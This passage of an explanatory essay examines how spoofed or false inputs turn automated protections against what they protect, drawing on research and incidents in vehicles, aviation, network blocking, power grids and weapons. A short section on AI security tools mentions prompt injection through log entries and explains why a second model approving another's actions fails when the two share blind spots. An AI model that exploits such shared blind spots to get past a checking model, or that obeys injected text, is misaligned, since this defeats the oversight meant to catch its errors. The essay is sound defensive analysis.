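A random ten seconds of spoofing would usually fail, but an attacker can wait for a vulnerable period, much as the attackers in the water treatment plant adapted to the detector. In each of six recorded drives, with well-chosen settings and up to two minutes per attempt, such an attack shifted the estimate far enough to take the vehicle off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the oncoming lane in at least 91%. The attack took less than 35 seconds on average. When the researchers chose the settings beforehand, by a method an attacker could use in practice,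 the rates fell to 84% and 81%.

These results come from recorded drives, with the car's steering response simulated. The attack also takes far more effort than a billboard, since the attacker has to follow the car while transmitting and know its position accurately. The design dates from 2018, and systems of that type relied on localisation software alone to keep the car on the road. A car that also compared its position with the lane markings in its camera images would have evidence independent of both GPS and the map. The figures may therefore not apply to current robotaxis, which would need to be tested separately. The mechanism is more general, because any filter that discards readings far from its own estimate can discard the true ones.

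### One false car at a traffic signal

A false position can also do harm in a system that doesn't steer the vehicle. The United States Department of Transportation sponsored I-SIG, a traffic signal system that received the speed and location of approaching cars by radio and adjusted its green lights to reduce delays. In field tests at junctions in Arizona and California, it cut total delay by 26.6%.

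Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, found that one car reporting false data could increase the total delay by up to 68.1%. This more than cancels the benefit:

(1 − 0.266) × (1 + 0.681) ≈ 1.234

so the junction would perform 23.4% worse than with no adaptive system at all. The cars' messages carried digital certificates, and Chen and colleagues assumed that these worked perfectly. The certificates confirmed which car had sent a message, but could not confirm that the car was where it claimed to be.

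A single car could strongly influence the plan, even though a junction may be serving a hundred or more, because the software took a shortcut. It had to finish each plan within the shortest permitted green light, usually five to seven seconds, and the roadside computers were too slow to plan many steps ahead in that time. Limited to a few steps, the software first looked for the plan that left the fewest cars unserved, and only then for the one with the least delay. A car that reported a very late arrival could therefore determine the plan for all the others.

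Faster computers would not remove the whole problem. Until about 95% of cars broadcast their position, the software has to use the cars that do to estimate where the others are, so one false report can add many nonexistent cars to the estimate. Chen and colleagues cite a forecast that reaching 95% would take 25 to 30 years.

A simulation of this second kind of attack at a real junction used traffic counts from an hour of video. The queues in the left-turn lanes grew until they spilled over and blocked the lanes beside them, so cars going straight on could not use their green lights either. The attacker's message had not described a blocked lane; the blockage occurred because the left-turn lanes were too short to hold the queues. While the jam lasted, 22% of vehicles needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally took half a minute.

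Chen and colleagues recommended better algorithms, faster roadside computers, and sensors at the junction to check what cars report. *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, by Shen, Wan and colleagues, later developed the idea of using sensors. A sensor lets the signal compare a car's message with a separate measurement, which a certificate does not. The 2018 figures come from simulations of one version of one system. They do not show that a single car can jam an ordinary traffic light, which takes no such messages.

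### False "pull up" warnings

A spoofed GPS position can steer a car only if the steering software accepts it. In an airliner, it more often sets off an alarm, and the pilots decide what to do. It therefore affects the aircraft's path less directly than the faulty sensors that have led automatic flight controls to push aircraft towards the ground.

A ground-proximity warning system compares an aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. If a false satellite signal makes the aircraft appear to be near a mountain, the system can announce "Terrain ahead. Pull up!" while the aircraft is at a safe altitude. Hunt reports in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (CNN, April 2026) that such warnings have become common enough to worry pilots' organisations. Most of the spoofing comes from armed forces that want to mislead drones and missiles. Airliners pick up the same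 signals by accident, because real satellite signals are very weak after travelling more than 20,000 km and a ground transmitter can easily drown them out.

About 900 flights a day encounter GPS interference, according to Benoit Figuet, whose company tracks it. That number includes jamming, which blocks the signal without replacing it, and is not a count of false warnings. Most cases occur around the Middle East, the Black Sea and the Baltic. Finland's transport agency received 1,704 reports of interference in 2025 and 421 in the first two months of 2026. At that rate, the 2026 total would be about 2,500.

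A false GPS signal can make several instruments wrong at once, because GPS supplies the time for the aircraft's clocks, the position on its map display and data for its weather radar. Agreement between them is then no evidence that they are right. Pilots have other sources that do not depend on GPS, including inertial sensors and radio beacons on the ground. Crews who know the affected regions can also anticipate the interference, which Finnair's chief flight instructor, Aleksi Kuosmanen, calls a daily nuisance that pilots manage.

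Pilots can discount a false warning, but Ron Hay, president of the international pilots' federation, fears that they will become desensitised: "That's the true danger. It's becoming normalized." One pilot told Hunt that crews sometimes switch off the terrain warning to silence it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, warns that trust in such systems can be hard to regain once lost, and that losing it may affect how crews respond to alerts.

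The odds formula from Petrov's case shows why this is hard to solve by telling pilots to be careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one flight in 100,000 is about to hit the ground, and that the alarm always sounds on that flight and sounds falsely on one other flight in 100,000. The odds that a warning is true are then about 1 to 1, and a sensible pilot climbs. If spoofing makes the alarm sound falsely on one flight in 20, the odds fall to about 1 to 5,000. A pilot who ignores the warning will then almost always be right, but will crash if the warning is true. Unlike Petrov, the pilot has only seconds to look for other evidence. Climbing is usually still the safer choice, because an unnecessary climb does little harm compared with a crash, but it is harder to keep doing it after the hundredth false alarm.

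GPS interference played some part in one disaster, mainly by keeping an aircraft in a dangerous place. On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines flight to Grozny in Russia lost GPS and reported "pull up" warnings near the airport. The aircraft failed twice to land in fog and turned back. Russian missiles aimed at a drone then exploded near it, as President Putin later acknowledged, and at least 38 of the 67 people on board died in the crash that followed. Figuet does not consider the interference the primary cause, but says that it prevented the aircraft from landing at its destination. Ramsey Faragher of the Royal Institute of Navigation says the flight would very probably have landed an hour earlier without it.

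Sometimes the only damage from spoofing is delay. In 2022, false satellite signals around Dallas airport confused air traffic controllers and delayed more than 230 departures, according to *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, from the US Government Accountability Office. Pilots navigated by ground beacons and radar instead of satellite signals.

The full audit, GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), found that the FAA had no defined way to detect all such interference in real time. FAA officials blamed tight budgets. The agency can therefore investigate only after someone reports a problem, so corrections take longer. AVweb's *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* adds that the FAA had not completed formal risk assessments for seven of the eight systems the auditors examined. The Department of Transportation accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations.

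GAO also described a weakness in the text messages that pilots and controllers exchange. The messages lack adequate protection against forgery, so an attacker could send one that cancels an aircraft's clearance to fly. The attacker would not need to falsify any instrument reading, and the crew would have little reason to doubt the message.

### Aircraft that are not there

The collision-avoidance system TCAS gives pilots less room for doubt than a terrain warning does. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders answer automatically, and calculates whether any aircraft is too close. According to *Safety vs. Security* (2019), TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, which shows the other aircraft in amber and announces "traffic". If that aircraft comes closer, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb or descend.

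Aviation has intentionally removed much of the deliberation that could follow a collision-avoidance alert. According to *On Perception and Reality in Wireless Air Traffic Communications Security* (2016), controllers may not interfere once a crew has received a resolution advisory. In certain autopilot modes, mostly on Airbus aircraft, the aircraft follows the advisory without pilot input, according to DEF CON's *ILS and TCAS Spoofing Demonstration*. These practices make sense when two real aircraft are seconds apart and there is no time to consult the controller, but they also mean that a spoofed aircraft can make a real one manoeuvre.

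*Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) simulated an attacker on the ground who answers an aircraft's queries as if from a second, nonexistent aircraft. The attacker triggered an alert in 44% of cases, and in 79% when the target was flying at lower altitudes. The resulting manoeuvre changed the target's altitude by 590 feet on average, more than half of the 1,000 feet of vertical separation that controllers normally keep between aircraft. In busy airspace, controllers might then have to give new instructions to many other aircraft, even if none were in danger of colliding.

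Pilots remain a partial safeguard. They can set TCAS to give traffic advisories only, which stops the false instructions but also the true ones. Thirty pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 faced simulated attacks on TCAS, ground-proximity warnings and landing guidance, and all three attacks significantly affected their flights.

In *On a Collision Course* (2024), Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues went beyond simulation and attacked the collision-avoidance system TCAS by radio in a laboratory. They note that TCAS is the last line of defence against mid-air collisions, and that Europe and the United States require it on practically every aircraft that weighs more than 5,700 kg or carries more than 19 passengers. The laboratory result makes the threat more credible, but a real attacker would also have to reach a moving aircraft.

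Accidental false alerts have already changed the flight paths of airliners. On 1 March 2025, crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received warnings of aircraft that were not there. One crew, at about 1,200 feet, reported that "there was something diving straight onto us", according to *Cruz Reveals Cause of False Traffic Alerts* (AirlineGeeks). Shepardson (2025) reported in *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts* that the alerts affected at least a dozen flights and that some crews abandoned their landings.

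Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee that oversees aviation, blamed the false TCAS alerts on the Secret Service and the Navy, which he said had tested anti-drone equipment on a radio band that TCAS also uses, despite an FAA warning not to. The Secret Service denied running any such test that day, according to *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* in Flying. However, the FAA found that the Secret Service had operated its system outside the agreed limits, according to a letter from the House Transportation Committee Democrats. This finding makes interference the more likely explanation.

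Stray transmissions on the wrong frequency were enough to create a convincing false aircraft, without anyone designing one. The crews could not safely wait to find out whether the warnings were real. The warnings were also easy to believe, because just over a month earlier a helicopter and an airliner had collided near the same airport, killing 67 people (Fortune, 2025).

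## Can automatic protection be turned against what it protects?

Collision avoidance is meant to keep aircraft apart, but a false signal can make it send a real aircraft off its path. Many other protections cut something off: a firewall blocks a sender, a hosting company suspends a customer, and an automatic switch disconnects a power line. Anyone who can make a healthy part of the system look dangerous may be able to get it cut off.

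An attacker can misbehave under someone else's name, so that the defence punishes an innocent party. An attacker can also misbehave openly while copying what innocent people send, so that the defence starts to treat innocent people's traffic as a sign of attack. Similar harm can happen by accident, when a protection reacts to a passing disturbance as if it were a lasting danger.

### Blocking by source address

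An intrusion detection system watches a network and reports suspicious events to people. An intrusion prevention system also acts on those events, for example by ending a connection or changing the firewall's rules. Intrusions are rare, so most alarms can be false even when the detector seems accurate. In a detection system, false alarms waste analysts' time, as van Oorschot (2019) notes in *Computer Security and the Internet*, but in a prevention system each one may cut off a legitimate user.

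An attacker can choose which users to cut off by forging their addresses, as in the invented firewall example, because a packet can arrive even if its sender address is false. Network Computing's *A Rookie's Guide to Defensive Blocks* warns that one person could use this to make a company block all users of the internet provider AOL, who were then a significant share of people online. The guide does not describe a recorded attack of this kind.

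Even a genuine address is weak evidence of who is responsible. Network Computing notes that a whole organisation may share one address, so blocking one attacker can block all their colleagues. Dial-up providers also reassigned addresses often, so a block meant for an attacker could shut out the next customer to receive the address.

Some blocking rules are harder to fool because they act only after a two-way exchange. When one computer asks to open a connection, the other replies to the address given in the request and waits for an answer. Someone who forged that address normally never sees the reply, so they cannot complete the exchange. A completed connection is therefore some evidence that the address is real, and that evidence is missing when a rule reacts to the first packet.

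Internet providers could stop most forgery at its source. Guidance from 1998 recommends that they accept packets from a client only if the source addresses belong to that client. Active Countermeasures' *TOR Network DOS Attack* says the problem persists 26 years later because some providers still don't filter this way. They have little incentive to, since filtering their own clients' packets mainly protects other people's networks.

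A defence can also block traffic by its destination instead of its sender. In *Automated Alerting for Black Hole Routing*, Puri (2007) connected an intrusion detector to routers that discard all traffic to a computer under attack. After tests on a small network of real routers, Puri judged such automation "both possible and desirable", because it reacts faster than a person. An attacker cannot use a forged address to make the routers single out an innocent sender. But the routers also discard legitimate traffic to the target, so the attacker still takes it offline. Discarding the traffic can still be worthwhile if the attack would otherwise overwhelm the rest of the network.

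### Forged scans against the Tor network

In October 2024, someone used forged addresses to attack Tor, a network that hides who is visiting which website by passing traffic through computers called relays, many of them run by volunteers. A small group of servers called directory authorities maintains the list of available relays. The Tor Project describes the attack in *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024).

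The attacker sent connection requests to computers around the internet and forged the source addresses to be those of Tor relays and directory authorities. To the recipients, Tor's computers seemed to be scanning for weaknesses. Automated systems then sent abuse complaints to the companies hosting Tor's computers, including OVH and Hetzner. Some companies suspended relay operators' accounts or blocked the addresses of directory authorities.

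The attacker only needed to send forged packets to third parties, not to Tor or the hosting companies. Each third party's software treated the packet it received as a scan and sent a complaint. The complaint was more credible than the packet because it came from an apparent victim. A hosting company that received complaints from many places might take them for independent confirmation, even though one person could have caused them all.

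The companies had reason to doubt the accusations. The campaign concentrated on relays that pass traffic only within the Tor network, which doesn't require contacting strangers' computers. A provider could also have checked whether the accused machine had sent the packets. According to gus, some of those involved refused to investigate, and this lack of diligence "inadvertently amplified the impact". Port scans are seldom emergencies, so the usual argument for acting without deliberation, that there is no time to think, was weak.

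The campaign took a few relays offline temporarily and did not affect Tor's users, though many volunteers had to answer the complaints. The Tor Project thinks the attacker wanted to get Tor's addresses onto blocklists. With help from InterSecLab and the security company GreyNoise, the Tor community traced the forged packets to their origin, and the source was offline by 7 November, 18 days after the first complaints.

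Some effects lasted longer. When the Tor Project described the incident the next day, some accounts were still suspended and some companies were still blocking directory authorities. Those blocks could harm relays that nobody had accused, because a relay that cannot reach most of the directory authorities drops off the list.

The forgery may have continued too. A computer replies to the sender address on a connection request, so if someone forges a Tor relay's address, the relay can receive answers to requests it never made. In the forum discussion of *Defending the Tor network*, one operator counted 431 such answers at one relay and 66 at another, but none at machines that had never run a relay. The second relay had started only after the announced shutdown. This is one person's measurement, but it is consistent with an attacker still targeting relays specifically.

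### Allergy attacks

Some defences generate their own blocking rules. Researchers built them because worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, can spread too fast for people to respond. These systems collect suspicious traffic, look for a pattern in it, called a signature, and block everything that matches. Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed how an attacker can make such a system produce signatures that match legitimate traffic, which the system then blocks.

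An experiment tested the idea on Autograph, a research system that marks computers making too many failed connection attempts. Autograph collects what those computers send, divides it into blocks, and turns the most common blocks into signatures. Two attacking computers behaved suspiciously enough to be marked, then sent fragments of ordinary requests for web pages. They did not need to forge an address. Autograph correctly marked the senders as suspicious, but its signatures then blocked content the attackers had copied from innocent users.

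The attack targeted three pages on the website of the University of Texas computer science department. When the fragments were long enough for Autograph to use, at least 80% of attack rounds produced a harmful signature. Chung and Mok had put the blocks that made up requests for those pages on a list of content that Autograph must never filter, but fragments cut at different points produced new blocks that were not on the list. Many of the signatures would have blocked every web request from Internet Explorer, then one of the dominant browsers.

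Autograph processed recordings that contained only the attack traffic. On a live network, other suspicious traffic would have competed to supply the most common blocks. Chung and Mok argue that an attacker could overcome this by using more computers, but they did not test it.

Chung and Mok doubted most of the remedies other researchers had suggested for this kind of manipulation. One was to compare each new signature with a stored sample of normal traffic and reject it if it matched, which they thought would be too slow and take too much memory. In an earlier experiment with five days of web traffic, generating signatures from a fairly small pool of suspicious traffic took up to ten minutes, long enough for a fast worm to do much of its damage.

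An attacker can also target future traffic. Many news sites put the date in their page addresses, so anyone can predict part of next week's addresses. A signature based on that part passes the check because it matches nothing in the stored sample, but it starts blocking readers when the date arrives. The delay would also make the cause harder to find.

Another proposal was to have many networks compare their candidate signatures, on the assumption that an attacker would manipulate only one network. Chung and Mok replied that the attacker could send the same traffic to all of them. A third proposal was to have a person approve each signature. This loses the speed that justified automation, and the person may struggle to pick out harmful signatures mixed in with many genuine ones. Chung and Mok added that administrators tend to switch off a system that needs a manual check every time.

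The remedy Chung and Mok trusted was to find out what makes an attack work. A system called Vigilante replays an attack in an isolated environment, calculates which properties of the input allowed it to succeed, and blocks only inputs with those properties. An ordinary web request does not have them, so an attacker cannot get it blocked by sending it alongside something harmful. Accurate detection is not enough, because a real attack can carry a copy of a legitimate request, and a poorly designed system may base its signature (the pattern it blocks) on the copy. Chung and Mok judged Vigilante safe from its design and did not test it.

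A year later, *Advanced Allergy Attacks* (Chung and Mok, 2007) described two attacks that a check against stored samples cannot stop if normal traffic has certain common characteristics. Chung and Mok experimented with two other signature systems, Polygraph and Hamsa, and concluded that the attacks would block between 10% and 100% of requests to CNN, Amazon and Google. These were research systems from about twenty years ago, so the percentages do not apply to products in use now. But the weakness could recur in any defence that learns what to block from traffic an attacker can send.

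### AI models that choose the response

A security tool built on an AI model could consider context that a fixed rule ignores, such as whether a Tor relay has any reason to scan strangers' computers. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) asks how much such tools should do on their own, now that similar models write software, defend it and test it for flaws.

Ghanem accepts that autonomous tools can do good work. In the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, programs working without human help found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted. They produced accepted repairs for 68% of the planted flaws and also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software. Because these results concern finding and repairing flaws, they are weak evidence on whether an opponent could trick such a program into disabling something healthy.

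Ghanem cites other research suggesting that a model's judgement can be easy to disturb. In one study, GPT-4 was asked whether programs were vulnerable. Renaming parts of a program changed its answer in about one case in six, and adding unrelated library functions changed it in about one case in four. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models may be steadier, but an attacker can use whichever changes still work. An attacker may also be able to hide instructions in text that the tool reads, such as a log entry (prompt injection).

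An obvious safeguard is to have a second model approve the response. Ghanem explains why this may help less than it seems to, using a formula from older research on software reliability. For a program that one model writes and another checks,

chance that a flaw escapes = (average chance that the first model makes it × average chance that the second misses it) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the two models tend to fail in the same situations. The same arithmetic applies when one model accuses a computer and another approves cutting it off. Suppose that 10% of cases are difficult, that each model errs in half of the difficult cases, and that neither errs in the rest. Each is then wrong 5% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in

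0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

of cases. But since both find the same cases difficult, they are both wrong in

0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%

of cases, which is ten times as many. The calculation is conservative for an attack, because an attacker can deliberately create the difficult cases.

Ghanem argues that models trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots, even when they come from different companies. One study cited in the article found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. Ghanem says nobody has yet measured shared failure across all three roles of writing, defending and testing, so that part of the argument remains a hypothesis. Tools that work differently, such as fixed code analysers or mathematical proofs, can independently check for the kinds of fault they cover.

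Ghanem would let tools take some actions without a person's approval. The article proposes five criteria for deciding how much a tool may do alone: how serious the consequences are, whether the action is reversible, how urgent it is, whether anyone can verify the grounds for it, and how exposed it is to an adversary. By these criteria, an AI tool handling the Tor complaints should have had little freedom to suspend accounts. The matter was not urgent, the provider could have checked the claim, and anyone able to forge packets could have produced it. The case for letting a tool block an address for a few minutes during a flood would be stronger. The framework is a reasoned proposal whose value will depend on whether organisations that use it make fewer harmful mistakes.

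### Cutting off customers to save the grid

Power grids have long used automatic disconnection. When a line touches a tree or equipment fails, switches cut it off within a fraction of a second, before the current can damage anything else. Another protection, called load shedding, disconnects customers when there is too little power for everyone.

A grid needs load shedding because generation and consumption must always stay almost equal. If consumption rises above generation, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal value, which is 60 Hz (cycles per second) in North America. Generators disconnect themselves if the frequency falls too far, because running too slowly can damage them. That leaves even less power, so the frequency falls faster and more generators disconnect. Load shedding is meant to interrupt this feedback by cutting off some customers first.

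Suppose that a grid is supplying 50,000 megawatts when an attacker switches on a million hijacked electric heaters of 2.5 kilowatts each. Consumption rises by 2,500 megawatts, or 5%. Before any generator reacts, the frequency falls at a rate of roughly

60 × 0.05 / (2 × *H*) Hz per second

where *H* measures the energy stored in the spinning generators, as the number of seconds for which it could supply their full output. If *H* is 4, the frequency falls by 0.375 Hz per second. If load shedding starts at 59.5 Hz and generators disconnect at 57.5 Hz, the first happens after 1.3 seconds and the second after 6.7. In reality, generators would increase their output and slow the fall, but a person would still have very little time to decide anything.

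If load shedding works in this example, it disconnects customers using about 2,500 megawatts, roughly the size of the attack, and the rest keep their power. If it fails and the whole grid collapses, the loss is 50,000 megawatts, or 20 times the size of the attack.

### Could hijacked appliances cause a blackout?

In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) proposed an attack on the power grid that doesn't require access to the grid's own computers. They simulated an attacker who controls many internet-connected, high-power appliances, such as air conditioners and heaters, and switches them on or off together. The five variants they examined could cause local power cuts and, in the worst cases, large-scale blackouts. In a passage quoted by Bitdefender, they explain that a large enough imbalance between supply and demand can push the grid's frequency to a level at which generators disconnect.

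Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, replied that this analysis did not model the protections that grids already have against sudden imbalances, including load shedding. They built a simulation of how those protections respond as a failure spreads and applied it to a large regional grid in North America. With the protections included, the effects were mostly contained.

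The main disagreement is therefore over what happens after the first imbalance. The failure can spread through the grid if generators disconnect and nothing else reacts, but load shedding can stop the spread if it acts first. Huang and colleagues have the better argument about ordinary conditions, because real grids do have these protections, but their result depends on the protections working as designed. Both simulations also assume that the attacker already controls enough appliances and can switch them simultaneously, so neither is evidence that anyone could gain that control.

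A contained attack can still do harm. In the invented example, load shedding saves the grid by cutting off customers, so an attacker who only wanted to cause a large power cut has succeeded. The attacker might also switch the remaining heaters off again while those customers are still without power, which would suddenly leave the grid with almost 5% too much generation. Whether the grid could absorb this second shock would depend on how quickly generators reduced their output.

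### Three voltage dips in Virginia

Protections can also set one another off without an attacker. Just after 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Switches correctly disconnected the line in 42 milliseconds, then automatically reconnected it, because many faults last only a moment and a retry usually restores power. This fault was permanent, so each retry caused another short circuit. NERC's *Incident Review* reports six short circuits within 82 seconds, each of which briefly cut the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

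Many data centres nearby had equipment that counted such dips. After one dip, they switched briefly to batteries and then returned to the grid. But equipment on a typical setting treated three dips within a minute as a sign of lasting trouble and kept the data centre on backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 of the roughly 1,500 megawatts lost in total left the grid at that point and did not return for hours.

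The first three dips lasted 166 milliseconds in total, but their effect lasted much longer because the counting rule latched and many data centres used the same rule. Some other data centres relied on a flywheel and a diesel engine, which someone usually also has to switch back manually, even after a single dip.

The line's switches retried because most faults clear, and the data centres counted dips because repeated dips can mean that the grid is failing. Each protection made sense separately, but the retries caused the dips that the data centres counted. NERC attributes most of the loss to this interaction and advises grid companies to consider such customers when they set their automatic retries.

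The grid coped in 2024. Its frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and its voltage at 7% above normal. Operators lowered the voltage by switching off equipment that raises it. Reconnecting all the data centres at once would have been another risk, because a sudden return of so much load can also upset the balance between supply and demand.

The larger event of 22 July 2026 included feedback. PJM reports that when data centres drawing about 3,000 megawatts disconnected, the grid's voltage rose, and another 1,099 megawatts then disconnected in response to the high voltage. The second loss was 37% as large as the first, which suggests a loop gain of about 0.37 on that pass, low enough for the disturbance to die out. PJM gives the total as about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the sum of the two losses, and calls the findings preliminary.

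PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu said that the data centres "should not disconnect from the grid" after a fault that the grid's protection had cleared normally. Wind and solar plants also used to disconnect during minor disturbances, and PJM approved voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. Six days before the 2026 event, the federal energy regulator ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards for data centres by the end of the year. That first phase will not set how large a disturbance data centres must tolerate without disconnecting. PJM expects that requirement in 2027.

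## Could a false signal set off automated weapons, and would a human operator stop them?

A missile strike can't be undone, whereas grid operators can reconnect a data centre that disconnected needlessly. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after their computers misidentified what was in the sky. Each launch depended on a human operator, and neither operator stopped it.

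### Two Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches interceptors at them. Its computers analyze each object and display the results as icons on the operators' screens, according to MIT Technology Review. The system also exchanges coded signals with friendly planes, a procedure called identification friend or foe (IFF). A Patriot can require a person to approve every launch, or it can launch at threats by itself in auto-fire mode.

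Scharre describes how, on 24 March 2003, an air-defence battery's computers misclassified a British Tornado aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system should have revealed the mistake but did not. The battery still needed a person's approval to fire, but the operator accepted the classification and authorised the launch, which killed both of the Tornado's crew.

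The failure of identification friend or foe (IFF) was foreseeable. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that IFF "performed very poorly" and had already done so in many training exercises. The panel also blamed the inability to combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors, SpaceNews reports. An operator who doubted the computer therefore had little other data to check it against.

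Training made Patriot officers less likely to doubt a false signal. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army had spent 12 years teaching them to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

After the Tornado's loss, the Army kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic launches. On 2 April, a battery's computers showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Electromagnetic interference had probably created the track, possibly because crews had set up their radars in a non-standard arrangement. The operator brought the battery to "ready" to prepare for a launch. But the battery was in auto-fire mode, which the operator either did not know or had forgotten, so it fired as soon as it was ready.

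The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot. When Scharre wrote in 2016, Army investigators still did not know why it had hit the fighter. The interceptor carries its own radar, and it may have found the fighter while searching for the nonexistent missile.

Under the standby order, a false track could not cause a launch unless a person acted, which would normally be a safeguard. It failed because the operator did not realise that moving to "ready" would let the system fire without any further human decision.

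The two aircraft made up 18% of the Patriots' 11 engagements in the war, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calls "unacceptable". The other nine apparently destroyed Iraqi missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, and the Defense Science Board still judged the Patriot a "substantial success". Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the Patriots shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights. That figure would matter to a pilot deciding whether it was safe to fly, but an operator deciding whether to trust a recommendation to fire would care more about the 18%.

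Scharre concedes that people did not prevent these errors, but argues that they kept the errors from being repeated. With nobody able to halt it, a fully autonomous Patriot could have kept shooting down friendly aircraft. He thinks the F/A-18 accident was too unusual to recur, but that Patriots could well have misidentified another aircraft as they did the Tornado. A day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it without killing anyone. Patriots had also repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training.

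This argument is persuasive, although it compares the war with a hypothetical one. The control it describes was also slow, because people changed the rules between engagements. The change did not save the F/A-18, since a different fault caused that accident. People could limit the number of errors this way only because the Patriots fired rarely. A weapon that fired hundreds of times an hour would have done most of its damage before anyone issued new orders.

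### Flash war

The Iraqi forces had no automated system that responded to the Patriots' mistakes. If both sides had such systems, a single false input might start a rapid exchange of fire that neither side wanted. Writers on military AI call this a "flash war", by analogy with the stock market flash crash, though there is no known example of one.

An exchange of fire might begin with a false radar track that makes one side's weapon fire at the other side's forces. The other side's sensors then detect a real attack, and its weapons fire back. From that point every input is true, so better sensors would not stop the exchange.

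Suppose that each side's weapons answer every shot with an average of 1.5 shots, ten seconds later. One mistaken shot brings 1.5 in reply, then 2.25, and so on. The tenth reply comes 100 seconds after the mistake and contains

1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 shots

By then the two sides have fired about 170 shots between them. A commander who needs five minutes to find out what is happening would probably intervene only after the weapons had run out of ammunition. If each side answered only every second shot, the exchange would total about two shots.

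Restraint by one side can be enough to end an exchange of fire between automated weapons. If one side fires two shots for every one it receives, the exchange still dies out as long as the other fires back fewer than one shot for every two it receives. But armed forces keep their rules for returning fire secret, so nobody can calculate beforehand whether an exchange would grow or die out. A side that holds back also risks losing forces if the attack is deliberate.

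Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but in war, Scharre writes, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". Asking the other side may not help either. In 1983, the Soviet leadership could have used the hotline to ask Washington whether the missiles that Petrov's computers reported were real. Scharre points out that the Americans would have denied launching them whether or not they had, so their answer would have been worthless. Each force therefore has to build its own means of stopping.

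### The RAND wargame

Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, explored such a crisis in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Their wargame set the United States and its Asian allies against China in a future where armed forces widely used autonomous systems. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems.

Some players made their systems more autonomous to show resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to escalation that the players had not intended. A government may also give its weapons more autonomy during a crisis, when a false input could do the most harm.

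Wong and colleagues also suggest that crewed forces may deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones. One possible reason is that destroying a drone kills nobody, so an attacker may see it as a small step.

RAND presented the study as exploratory, and one game can prove very little. Even if such a crisis had only a 5% chance of escalating, about one game in twenty would escalate. The game's designers also decided how the autonomous systems behaved and how fast they acted, which affects the outcome. Players who risk nothing may behave differently from leaders responsible for millions of lives. To show that speed caused the escalation, researchers would have to run the same crisis many times with fast and slow systems and compare the results. The wargame does show how unintended escalation could happen, and that people chose to loosen their own control, which a purely technical analysis might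 miss.

### Does slower human control make war safer?

Some military planners think that keeping people in control could lose battles. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new guidance on how American forces choose targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on the unpublished document, which envisages AI starting actions while people monitor them. The guidance says that the speed of future war and opponents' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

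The planners are right that if an opponent can complete an attack before a person reacts, a side that requires human approval will lose the engagement. But the opponent can reason the same way, and if both sides drop the requirement, they create the conditions for a flash war.

Others doubt that military AI brings many new kinds of risk. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that the Israeli Harpy, which hunts radars without an operator, has existed since the early 1990s. People also misread radar screens long before AI was involved. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's computers had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

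This objection is right about the kinds of error, but automation can increase their scale because copies of a program share its flaws and act before anyone can correct them.

The risk of escalation depends heavily on what a weapon is allowed to hit. A gun that destroys incoming missiles over its own ship gives the enemy little new reason to fire, even if it sometimes shoots at nothing. The case for responding within seconds is also strongest for this kind of weapon. Most of the escalation risk comes from weapons that can strike the other side's ships or launchers without approval, and these usually have less need to respond that fast. The Patriot falls between the two types because it is intended for defence against missiles but can also destroy aircraft.

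### Decoys

A decoy is a false input that an enemy supplies on purpose, such as a cheap drone that looks like a bomber on radar. It can make a defender waste ammunition and can expose hidden defences, because a radar has to transmit to detect targets and every launch shows where the launcher is.

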